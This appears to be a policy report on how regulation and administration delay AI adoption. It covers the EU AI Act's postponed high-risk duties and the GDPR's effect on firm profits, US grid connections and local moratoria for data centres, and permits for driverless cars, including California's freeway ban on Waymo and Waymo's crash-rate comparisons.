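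The firm can learn only from the standard whether it will get 150 or 60, so postponing the duties does not by itself settle the question. But the new law confirms an exemption that helps firms that launch early. If a provider has lawfully sold a type of system before the duties begin, it can go on selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launches before December 2027 can therefore count on the higher return as long as it does not significantly change the tool's design. This encourages early release but penalises later improvement, which is a poor fit for products that developers improve through use. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

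Most of the European evidence on whether companies actually hold back comes from their own statements. In a 2025 Commission consultation, 77.5 percent of the AI developers that answered (62 companies) named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle to implementing the Act. Among 44 companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, 75 percent complained of ambiguous requirements or missing guidance, and 52.5 percent of late standards. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, and their answers do not show how many projects they dropped.

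The Act's duty to train staff in AI is a slightly better test, because it has applied since February 2025. It required a "sufficient level" of AI literacy without saying what was sufficient. In the same survey, 54 percent of respondents said that this uncertainty had cost them extra, although they were already training their staff. The new law asks companies only to take measures that support AI literacy.

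The Commission's estimate of what the missing standards would cost is weak. Its staff started with a 2021 estimate that high-risk providers would pay €200 million to €600 million a year, and assumed that costs would rise by 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million. The 34 percent comes from the survey of 44 companies, and the published shares suggest that only 15 or 30 of them answered this question. Two fifths of those gave no figure. The average increase is 34 percent if those companies are counted as expecting none, and about 57 percent if they are left out. The staff wrote that there were no reliable calculations of what the Act costs businesses.

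Even the highest total, €804 million a year, is about 0.1 percent of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communication sector added in 2022. Spread over the whole sector, that is too little to slow AI much. If the Act does slow AI, it is more likely to do so by deterring firms from starting projects, an effect that a survey of compliance costs leaves out.

### What data protection law did to profits

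Researchers have had time to study the effect of the GDPR on companies. The most widely quoted figures come from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a working paper on about 700,000 patent-holding companies in 61 countries. The GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so some industries outside Europe are far more exposed to it than others. The paper measures exposure as the share of each industry's output in each country that went to the EU in 2010. It then compares more and less exposed companies before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

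Profits at exposed companies fell by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while there was no significant effect on large ones, as we would expect when compliance has a high fixed cost.

Anything else that hurt trade with Europe after 2018 would also look like an effect of the GDPR, a weakness in the design that the researchers discuss. The database over-represents large, old and productive companies and covers only about two years of enforcement.

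In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, the published version, Frey and Presidente (2024) used a stricter comparison that left out companies based in the EU, counted only sales to consumers, and controlled for other shocks to European demand. Using data from 31 countries, they found that profits fell by 2.1 percent at exposed technology companies, that sales did not change, and that the effect faded after a year. They do not necessarily interpret the link as causal. The 2.1 percent covers only technology companies, so it does not directly correct the 8 percent, but it is the better figure to rely on. The result suggests a one-off cost of adapting rather than a lasting burden.

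Lower profits also do not necessarily mean delayed deployment. Frey and Presidente cite more direct evidence, including Jia and colleagues' finding that less venture capital went to technology companies after the GDPR, and Miller and Tucker's finding that American hospitals under stricter privacy rules adopted fewer data-intensive technologies. Frey and Presidente's own study found that companies patented more as they developed ways to comply.

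Johnson (2023) concludes in a review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, that most studies find harm to companies. He adds that suitable control groups are hard to find, and that researchers have also documented gains in privacy. These findings don't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the GDPR imposed new costs and unclear wording at the same time.

### What the postponement gave up

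Critics see the sixteen-month delay as a loss of protection. A provider of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers does not yet have to show that it checked its data for bias or that a person can overrule the result. People still have rights under the GDPR and discrimination law, but a rejected applicant who suspects a faulty system has to find the fault herself. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and Amnesty's Joshua Franco said the changes weakened already weak transparency requirements.

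Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl called the package an attack on digital rights and traced it to lobbying by large technology companies. On this view, the claim that the Act is a barrier to innovation is the industry's own framing. The evidence partly supports them, since companies supplied most of the testimony that the Act was holding them back. But the standards bodies themselves reported that the standards were late.

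The critics' complaint about method is harder to answer, because the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. It estimated what companies would save but put no value on the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings figures overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that some of the changes could increase legal uncertainty. Consumer groups and some standards bodies had also told the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance at all. A company that has seen one deadline move has reason to expect another postponement and put off compliance work.

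Other researchers expect the rules to speed up adoption. Niestadt cites Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act sets guardrails rather than barriers, and that legal clarity and public trust could make companies more confident about using AI. An insurer may buy a hiring tool more readily if its lawyers can point to a completed conformity assessment. Some evidence supports part of this argument. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that staff use existing and expected laws, including the AI Act, to persuade managers to pay for work on responsible AI. That shows regulation increases spending on safeguards, which may or may not lead to more use of AI. The Commission also cites a Cisco survey in which 96 percent of organisations said the benefits of investing in privacy outweighed the costs. The respondents were security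 and privacy professionals, who were in effect assessing their own work.

The high-risk duties have never applied, so adoption figures can reflect only how companies behaved in anticipation of them. Eurostat data that the Commission used in 2025 put AI use at 13.5 percent of EU companies with ten or more employees and 41 percent of large ones. The duties cannot have caused that gap directly, though fear of them may have widened it. After December 2027, researchers will be able to test the duties' effect better by comparing listed uses with similar unlisted ones, such as pricing life insurance with pricing car insurance.

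The Commission expects 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to fall under the high-risk rules, but many companies do not know exactly which systems those are. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized companies in 2025, the difficulty they named most often, at 30 percent, was uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules applied. Some of them may therefore be putting off projects that the high-risk rules would not have covered.

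## Grid connections and local permission for data centres in the United States

European rules delay the release and use of AI systems. In the United States, slow administration has more effect on an earlier step, the supply of computing power. A data centre needs a grid connection, which can take years to arrange. It also needs local permission, which many towns and counties have temporarily stopped granting.

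### How a data centre gets its power

Suppose a developer plans a data centre in Ohio that will draw 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American homes use on average. After securing a site, the developer asks the local utility for a connection, and engineers must work out whether the grid can carry the extra demand. Supply and consumption must match at every moment, and a line that carries too much power heats up, sags and eventually fails. IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), a think tank paper arguing for faster connections, describes how engineers model the grid under stress to identify the additional lines, substations and transformers it would need, which the industry calls network upgrades.

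The studies serve a purpose. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect together, which raised the grid's frequency.

Utilities normally plan for the hour of the year when the grid is under the most strain. A large user usually gets "firm" service, meaning that the utility builds enough capacity to meet the user's expected demand in every hour, according to *Speed to Power*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Kahrl and Frick, 2026). A region with plenty of spare power on an April night may therefore still need a new power line before a data centre can open.

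Several organisations may have to study the same connection request. The owner of the local low-voltage network studies requests to join it, and the owner of the high-voltage lines usually studies the largest requests. In much of the country, a regional grid operator also runs the high-voltage network and checks that it stays reliable. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 10-megawatt user in the Midwest, whose request would probably go to two companies and then to the regional operator. Ohio belongs to PJM, the largest regional operator, which serves 67 million people across 13 states and the District of Columbia.

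The developer learns from the studies what the connection will cost. In many places, the user whose request first makes an upgrade necessary pays for all of it, even if others benefit later. Elsewhere, the utility spreads the cost over all its customers. Construction begins once the developer has signed an agreement, and is often the longest step. American Transmission Company, which owns high-voltage lines in the upper Midwest, expects its planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months. If the user needs a line extension, building it takes another 18 to 60 months, for a total of two to six and a half years. Kahrl and Frick found no broad effort to find ways to shorten construction.

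No single authority can promise a developer a date by which a data centre will have both its grid connection and its local permits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and the wholesale market, where utilities buy power. States regulate local distribution and the prices that final customers pay, and decide where power plants may be built. Cities and counties control zoning and building permits.

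The developer also has to use the utility that owns the local wires. In August, Howland (2026) reported in the trade publication Utility Dive that Microsoft was in a dispute over the terms of service for a planned data centre in Wisconsin. Another developer, PowerHouse Hillwood, accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a project.

### The queue for power plants and the queue for users

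Power plants also have to generate the 300 megawatts. New plants join the grid through a separate procedure with its own queue, and their waiting times are easy to mistake for those of data centres.

According to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures, power plants and storage totalling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid. In 2025 the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, and the median time to commercial operation was more than five. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a firm that compiles the data with the lab, puts the median wait at 5.5 years for plants completed in 2025 and 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026. Most of the capacity in the queue will probably never be built. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by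 the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

Electricity users' waiting times are harder to establish because each utility handles requests differently. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, write that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026) says that users above 200 megawatts typically wait at least five. Both figures come from policy briefs and are less reliable than the laboratory's medians for power plants, though they are broadly consistent with American Transmission Company's range of two to six and a half years, depending on the site.

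The two queues affect each other, since a utility may be unable to supply a new user until someone builds a new plant. Kahrl and Frick write that in some areas the connection procedure for power plants may be the main bottleneck for data centres. PJM is about 6.8 gigawatts short of the supply it needs for a reliable grid, and it expects data centres to account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth between 2024 and 2030. By contrast, California's grid operator reported more than 2.5 gigawatts of supply beyond the reliability standard, after the state added nearly 36 gigawatts of capacity since 2020 (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). California expects its data centres to add only 1.8 gigawatts of demand by 2030.

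Speculative requests for grid connections lengthen the wait for everyone. Developers learn what a site will cost only after the utility has studied it, so they have a reason to apply in several places and keep only the cheapest site. If the utility studies requests one at a time, each withdrawal can force it to redo the studies for requests further back in the queue.

Some queues are implausibly long. Kahrl and Frick told a webinar that the Texas utility Oncor had more than 180 gigawatts of prospective demand from large users in May 2026. IFP cites projections that the United States might need to add just over 100 gigawatts by 2030 to keep most AI data centres in the country. A large part of Oncor's 180 gigawatts must therefore be duplicate requests, plans for the distant future or projects that nobody will build.

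Planners have to guess how much of this demand is real, and a wrong guess may leave households paying for unused lines or make real data centres wait. In its middle forecast for 2025, the California Energy Commission proposed counting 70 percent of the demand from data centres with a signed service agreement, 33 percent from those with an active application, and none from those that had only inquired. If data centres had signed for 1,000 megawatts, applied for 3,000 and inquired about 6,000, planners would prepare for 1,690 megawatts instead of 10,000. Texas now requires users of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about similar requests they have made elsewhere, and leaves them out of the forecasts used for transmission planning until they have signed a connection agreement.

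### Six federal orders instead of one rule

FERC had already dealt with similar problems in the queue for power plants, but its reforms did not cover electricity users. Its 2003 rules had utilities study plants one by one, and by the early 2020s the queue had passed 2,000 gigawatts, more than the country's installed capacity. Order 2023 made utilities study plants in groups, required developers to pay deposits and prove they controlled their sites, and charged them for withdrawing. Utilities had previously only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish studies on time, and the order set firm deadlines with financial penalties.

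On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright relied on a rarely used power to direct FERC, an independent agency, to consider a national rule for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the grid. He wanted a decision by the end of April 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC announced that it would act by the end of June, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June* (2026).

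On 18 June 2026 FERC issued six separate orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction. Each operator had to explain why its existing rules were adequate for large users or propose better ones. FERC listed five matters for them to address:

- faster studies of requests
- protection of other customers from the costs of upgrades
- rules for data centres with their own power plants
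- new services for users that can reduce their consumption on request
- joint studies of power plants and the large users near them

FERC said the six regions differ too much for one rule to be the most efficient solution. A national rule would also have taken longer, two to five years by American Action Forum's estimate, and been easier to challenge in court. State regulators had warned FERC in April not to take over their powers, and energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought the regional orders would protect FERC from lawsuits for now.

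The six operators serve nearly two thirds of American electricity demand, so this choice left out the rest. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* points out that companies outside the operators' territories do not have to consider any reform for now, though FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, has not ruled out a national rule later. Most of Texas, including Oncor's territory, lies outside FERC's jurisdiction. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with FERC's expectations on the five matters and found that only 6 of the 30 combinations of operator and matter plausibly met them.

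The orders gave the grid operators until 17 August to respond (Mondaq, *FERC Issues Pivotal Show Cause Orders To Grid Operators*, 2026), but FERC extended the deadline to mid-November. All six have now filed, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares their proposals.

| Grid operator | Region | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Ohio, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and ten other states | One 12-month study for power plants and users together; earlier connection for users that can cut consumption |
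| SPP | Central United States | A limit on how much of an upgrade other customers pay for; a service for users that switch off when power is expensive |
| MISO | Midwest and parts of the South | Standard contracts for recovering the cost of upgrades; a public dashboard |
| NYISO | New York | New procedures for users of 50 megawatts or more, with a choice of service levels |
| CAISO | California | Local utilities stay in charge; a flexible connection for the interim |
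| ISO-NE | New England | Users that want firm service must bring new power supply; an exit fee |

The proposals shift costs and risk to developers. SPP would let other customers share upgrade costs of at most $500,000 per megawatt, up to a total of $25 million. If a 300-megawatt data centre needed upgrades worth $100 million, its owner would pay $75 million of that over up to 40 years. States are making similar changes. From January 2027 Virginia will charge large customers for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they have contracted, and at least 60 percent of the generation. A data centre that contracted 300 megawatts and used only 100 would still pay for 255 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 180 of generation. Such terms make doubtful projects more expensive to propose, which should shorten the queue, but they also deter small developers without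 the cash.

PJM's plan goes furthest. It would study power plants and electricity users together in one year instead of two, and developers would have to show earlier that they are ready to build (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). But the data centre companies' trade group told PJM's board in October that the combined process could be more complicated and cause longer delays (The Business Times, *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*).

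Even if the plan works, it will help only later in the decade. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026), a trade report on the filing, reports that the new process would start in late 2027 and that the first projects would finish it in 2029, more than three years after Wright's directive. Those projects would still need whatever upgrades the study had identified. If construction takes the 18 to 60 months that American Transmission Company expects, cutting a year from the study would shorten the total time for study and construction from 42 months to 30 with the shortest construction time, and from 84 to 72 with the longest.

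The offer to flexible users could save more time, because it would let a data centre open while construction goes on. PJM would connect these users early if they agreed to cut their consumption within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. To make the cuts, a data centre could run on its own generators or batteries, or move computing work elsewhere.

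According to IFP, the grid software company Camus Energy studied six real candidate sites in one utility's territory within PJM. It found that a 500-megawatt data centre could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. The data centre would need on-site energy for 40 to 70 hours a year, because grid power was available more than 99 percent of the time. These modelled results cover one territory and assume that the data centre also arranges new generating capacity of its own. For the country as a whole, researchers at Duke University estimated that the grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand with little expansion if users accepted cuts averaging 0.25 percent of the year, or about 22 hours. If these estimates are roughly right, much of the wait comes from the rule that the grid must be able to serve every user in every hour.

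FERC and the states still disagree about who may impose such conditions. In August PJM presented a framework under which new large users would bring their own power or risk losing supply before households in an emergency (Infobae, *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año*, 2026). Two months later FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large users that lacked matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). FERC has been quicker to speed up generation, and in June it approved a temporary fast track in PJM for power plants of at least 250 megawatts.

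### Moratoria and ballots

While federal regulators were trying to speed up connections, many local governments stopped issuing permits. In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approvals or construction) on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York instead became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July.

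Other states hesitated to follow, but by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton 2026), a report for E&E News. Most of these measures give officials time to write standards and are not outright bans. Aton adds that local opponents find it easier to influence a council than a state legislature, and that companies now face hundreds of local governments with different rules.

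The pauses vary in length and in what they stop. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes several. The Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a tied vote, then adopted a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. Marshalltown, Iowa, paused applications for four months in August and was still arguing about its zoning rules in November. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing pause until the end of June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted a pause on 10 November, although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there.

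Voters have nearly always supported restrictions in local ballots on data centres. Greenwood cites Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections, which counted at least 50 local measures about data centres in 13 states during 2026. By 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, people had voted on 47 of them, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Some of these votes imposed new limits, while others rejected proposals that would have encouraged building. The measures are not a representative sample of American communities, because a measure tends to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project or a council wants backing for a rule. Even so, the results give council members elsewhere good reason to think that approving a data centre is politically risky.

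### What the opponents object to

The best-supported complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. Majkut and colleagues report that wholesale prices have risen by as much as 267 percent in areas around data centres. That is the extreme case, and the wholesale price is only part of a household's bill, which also depends on factors such as wartime fuel prices. But PJM says that the shortage of new generation is driving up prices, and attributes nearly all its expected growth in demand to data centres. Camus estimated that each gigawatt of data centres with ordinary firm service adds $764 million to the cost of supplying the system. At that rate, the 300-megawatt project in Ohio would add about $230 million, some of which other customers would pay unless the state prevented it.

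A local moratorium does little about this problem, because wholesale electricity prices and transmission costs spread across a region. A town that refuses a data centre can still pay more for power because of one in the next county. A charge like Virginia's addresses the problem more directly.

Local refusal makes more sense when the harm is local. The draft law in Memphis lists water and wastewater, noise, vibration, lighting, air quality, traffic and the burden on emergency services, along with the backup generators and substations that large data centres may need. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said that such facilities "don't belong anywhere in Idaho". A city without rules on these local effects has reason to pause and write them before a developer with a valid application can build under the old zoning.

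Residents also have little say in the rest of the procedure. The utility and the developer negotiate the service agreement, the grid operator runs the studies, and a state commission sets the rates in technical proceedings. Even the regulators may lack the information they need. A bill in Pennsylvania would give the state's utility commission access to confidential agreements so that it could check the utilities' forecasts of demand. For people living next to the site, the zoning hearing or the ballot may be their only chance to stop the project. This helps to explain why people use local votes to protest about electricity bills, which a city council cannot fix.

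A 135-day pause is better designed than an open-ended review in that it has a deadline developers can plan around. Extensions like Edmond's weaken that advantage, and a developer may then do better to look for land in another county.

### Do the delays slow AI nationally?

A data centre's location matters little for most purposes. An insurer's claims tool works as well from Texas as from Ohio, so a refusal in one county slows the insurer's use of AI only if it reduces the computing power available nationally or makes it more expensive.

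By one count, 75 data centre projects were blocked or delayed in early 2026. That number is a poor guide to lost computing power because it counts cancelled and delayed projects together, and some of them may have moved elsewhere. Developers often apply for several sites when they intend to build on one, so a blocked project may have been the second or third choice for a data centre that opens on schedule in another state.

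A short pause may also cause no delay if it falls within the years when the developer is waiting for the grid anyway. It matters when the developer needs the permit before the utility will begin its studies. A late refusal is worst, because a developer that loses its site after two years of studies has to join another queue and may start again from the beginning. A few late refusals of large projects could therefore delay more capacity than many early pauses. The spread of local moratoria also makes moving harder, because each one reduces the number of places with spare power, suitable land and a willing council.

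Developers can avoid much of the wait for the grid by generating power on their own sites. Majkut and colleagues report that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects developers to build more than 40 gigawatts of data centres that run this way, and that another firm, Halcyon, has identified 28 gigawatts of gas plants under development for the purpose. Those 28 gigawatts alone would cover more than a quarter of the 100 gigawatts that IFP thinks the country may need by 2030. Majkut and colleagues point out that many of these plants may never be finished, and some will seek a grid connection later.

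On-site power still needs local permission, and gas turbines add to the noise and emissions that neighbours object to. The rules on paying for the grid may also become less generous. A data centre that uses 300 megawatts and generates 250 of them on site may now be able to count as a 50-megawatt user of the grid. PJM has proposed that retail customers could subtract at most 50 megawatts of their own generation, with some exemptions, so the same data centre would count as a 250-megawatt user. Its owner would then pay for much more of the grid as a backup, and other customers would no longer cover that cost.

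C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has said that chips, not power, are the bottleneck. If he is right, the delays described so far have done little to reduce the country's computing power. Factories make a limited number of AI chips each year, and as long as the country has enough powered buildings to hold them, chips meant for a delayed site in Ohio can go to Texas instead. Slow grid connections reduce total computing power only when there are more chips than places to run them. If chips are the bottleneck, faster connections would not bring more AI into use until TSMC and its suppliers had expanded.

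Wei sells chips, and his customers have good reason to tell him that they cannot get enough of them. The people who call power the constraint also have interests, since IFP was arguing for a change in the rules and PJM was asking FERC to approve a plan. Their figures, a seven-year wait and a shortfall of 6.8 gigawatts, show that the grid is under strain, but not how many finished chips are idle for lack of electricity. American AI companies have kept investing hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests that they expect to find power for most of what they buy, though perhaps at a higher price and in less convenient places.

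Both claims can be true for different years. The data centres that open this year received their grid connections some time ago or brought their own power, so the supply of chips may well limit them. A developer that joins a connection queue today may wait until 2029 or later, and by then chip factories may have expanded faster than the grid. Slow connections would then limit total data-centre capacity, and the reforms now before FERC would come too late to help the first of those projects.

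The delay would be largest for the biggest sites, because a data centre for training the largest models is harder to split among five towns than one that answers customers' questions. The developer could build the training site abroad instead, and IFP fears that it would. American policymakers may count that as a loss, but the insurer could still use a model trained there.

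## Driverless cars: permits, vehicle standards and the cost of waiting

A driverless car has to satisfy rules that lawmakers wrote for vehicles with a person at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public in cars with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020. Yet its whole driverless fleet was 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The industry's supporters blame regulation for much of this slow spread. Waymo publishes its crash rates, which can be used to estimate roughly how delay affects the number of crashes.

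### Who has to agree before a car can drive itself

In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for building vehicles, and the states decide who may drive them. Many of the federal standards assume a human driver, for example by specifying how brake pedals and mirrors must work. A company that wants to sell a car without these parts has to ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, got the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The law has long limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles in any twelve months.

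Waymo avoided this procedure by putting its system into cars that still have a steering wheel, so the cap cannot explain the size of its fleet. A company that built the maximum number allowed for two years would have 5,000 cars, more than Waymo has today. The cap would constrain a manufacturer that wanted to sell tens of thousands of cars a year.

Only Congress can change the cap. The main bill on driverless vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would create federal safety standards for them and override state laws that restrict or prohibit them. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that versions introduced in 2017 and 2021 failed, and that an association of small truckers opposes the new one because it would let driverless trucks run without independent safety checks. The bill was still pending in June, according to Mondaq's *House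 Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). In May, the House committee that handles trucking operations, a different one, voted 62 to 2 for a separate framework for driverless trucks. Under that framework, manufacturers would have to show in a documented "safety case" that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver, and the Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard.

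Old rules sometimes ban driverless vehicles by accident. Federal rules require warning signs on the road around a broken-down truck, and a truck with nobody on board cannot put them out. In 2023 Waymo, which then had a trucking division, and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked to use beacons mounted on the cab instead. The government refused, and the companies sued. According to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), a settlement in October 2025 gave Aurora a waiver that it had to renew every three months and that no other company could use. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported a wider exemption in November 2026.

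The sign rule is a strong example of badly designed regulation, if that means regulation whose delay or cost brings no protection. The companies' own studies found that drivers reacted similarly to beacons and signs, and a person has to walk along the road to put out signs. Reason's publisher campaigns for lighter regulation, but the government also conceded some doubt when it announced its own study of the signs after refusing the waiver.

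States add their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and commercial deployment, and companies carrying paying passengers also need authorisation from the Public Utilities Commission (California DMV, 2021). The DMV issued deployment permits to Waymo and its rival Cruise in 2021. Waymo had been allowed to test with safety drivers since 2014 and without them since October 2018, according to Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018).

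The permits specify places, hours, weather and speeds. The California DMV's published list shows that WeRide may drive only in San Jose and Santa Clara, during the day, at up to 50 miles an hour. Expansion can again involve both agencies. In November 2025 the DMV opened nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, but the company still had to wait for the Commission before it could carry passengers in San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

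Under rules that California's DMV approved in April 2026, a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for deployment (Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days for each phase, a short delay compared with the years it takes to develop the system.

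Local officials in California cannot refuse robotaxis, and state senator Dave Cortese has complained about this (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The new rules do let local officials order the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to Sierra Daily News. Other states still ban driverless vehicles, according to a lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Officials in some of the largest American cities are also reluctant to let Waymo in, citing traffic disruption and lost driving jobs (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

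### California's bar on freeway driving

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones. The company stopped freeway service, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software fix and resumed the service in July. In its recall report to NHTSA (2026), Waymo said that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone.

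Waymo's cars later began entering closed freeway lanes again. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 cases since 1 October. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo tightened the limits on its freeway driving on 6 November, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in any of the closed lanes and that its cars hit nothing.

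On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo may still use other streets. The DMV will review the restriction once the company supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

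Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other state. It had offered them in only five of the 15 metropolitan areas it serves (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It had finished the software update for hand signals but was still working on the fix for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

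The order was narrow and quick, and it came after Waymo had twice failed to fix the problem itself. But the DMV has set no date and has not published how much evidence it will require, which makes it hard for Waymo to plan. Meanwhile, some rides will take longer and may cost more than an Uber (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

Most of the freeway delay has technical causes. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* explains that a car in a confusing situation can usually brake at city speed, but at 100 kilometres an hour it needs more distance to stop, and a remote helper may answer too late. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's newer software, which learns from examples instead of following written rules, has trouble with details such as a gap between two cones.

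### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, the rate was 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

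Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They raised the injury rate because drivers do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent.

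Waymo's staff developed the method and described it in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (0.28 against 1.49 per million miles).

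Waymo's advantage in all police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. It had no advantage in Austin, where it had driven only about half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish enough data.

Several things are missing from these comparisons:

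- Neither covers freeways, so they cannot settle whether California was right to bar Waymo from them.
- Waymo has not driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths.
- A car that enters a construction zone or passes a stopped school bus does not count unless it crashes.
- The average human driver may be drunk, distracted or in an old car. Critics therefore say the comparison mostly shows the value of modern sensors and automatic braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.
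- Robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. This cannot explain the whole gap, since crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent less common for Waymo.

### What a year's delay costs

Waymo's published rates imply that for every 100 million miles its cars drive in place of people, they avoid

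(3.77 − 0.67) × 100 = 310 injury crashes,

of which (0.21 − 0.01) × 100 = 20 are serious. These are crashes, and each may hurt more than one person.

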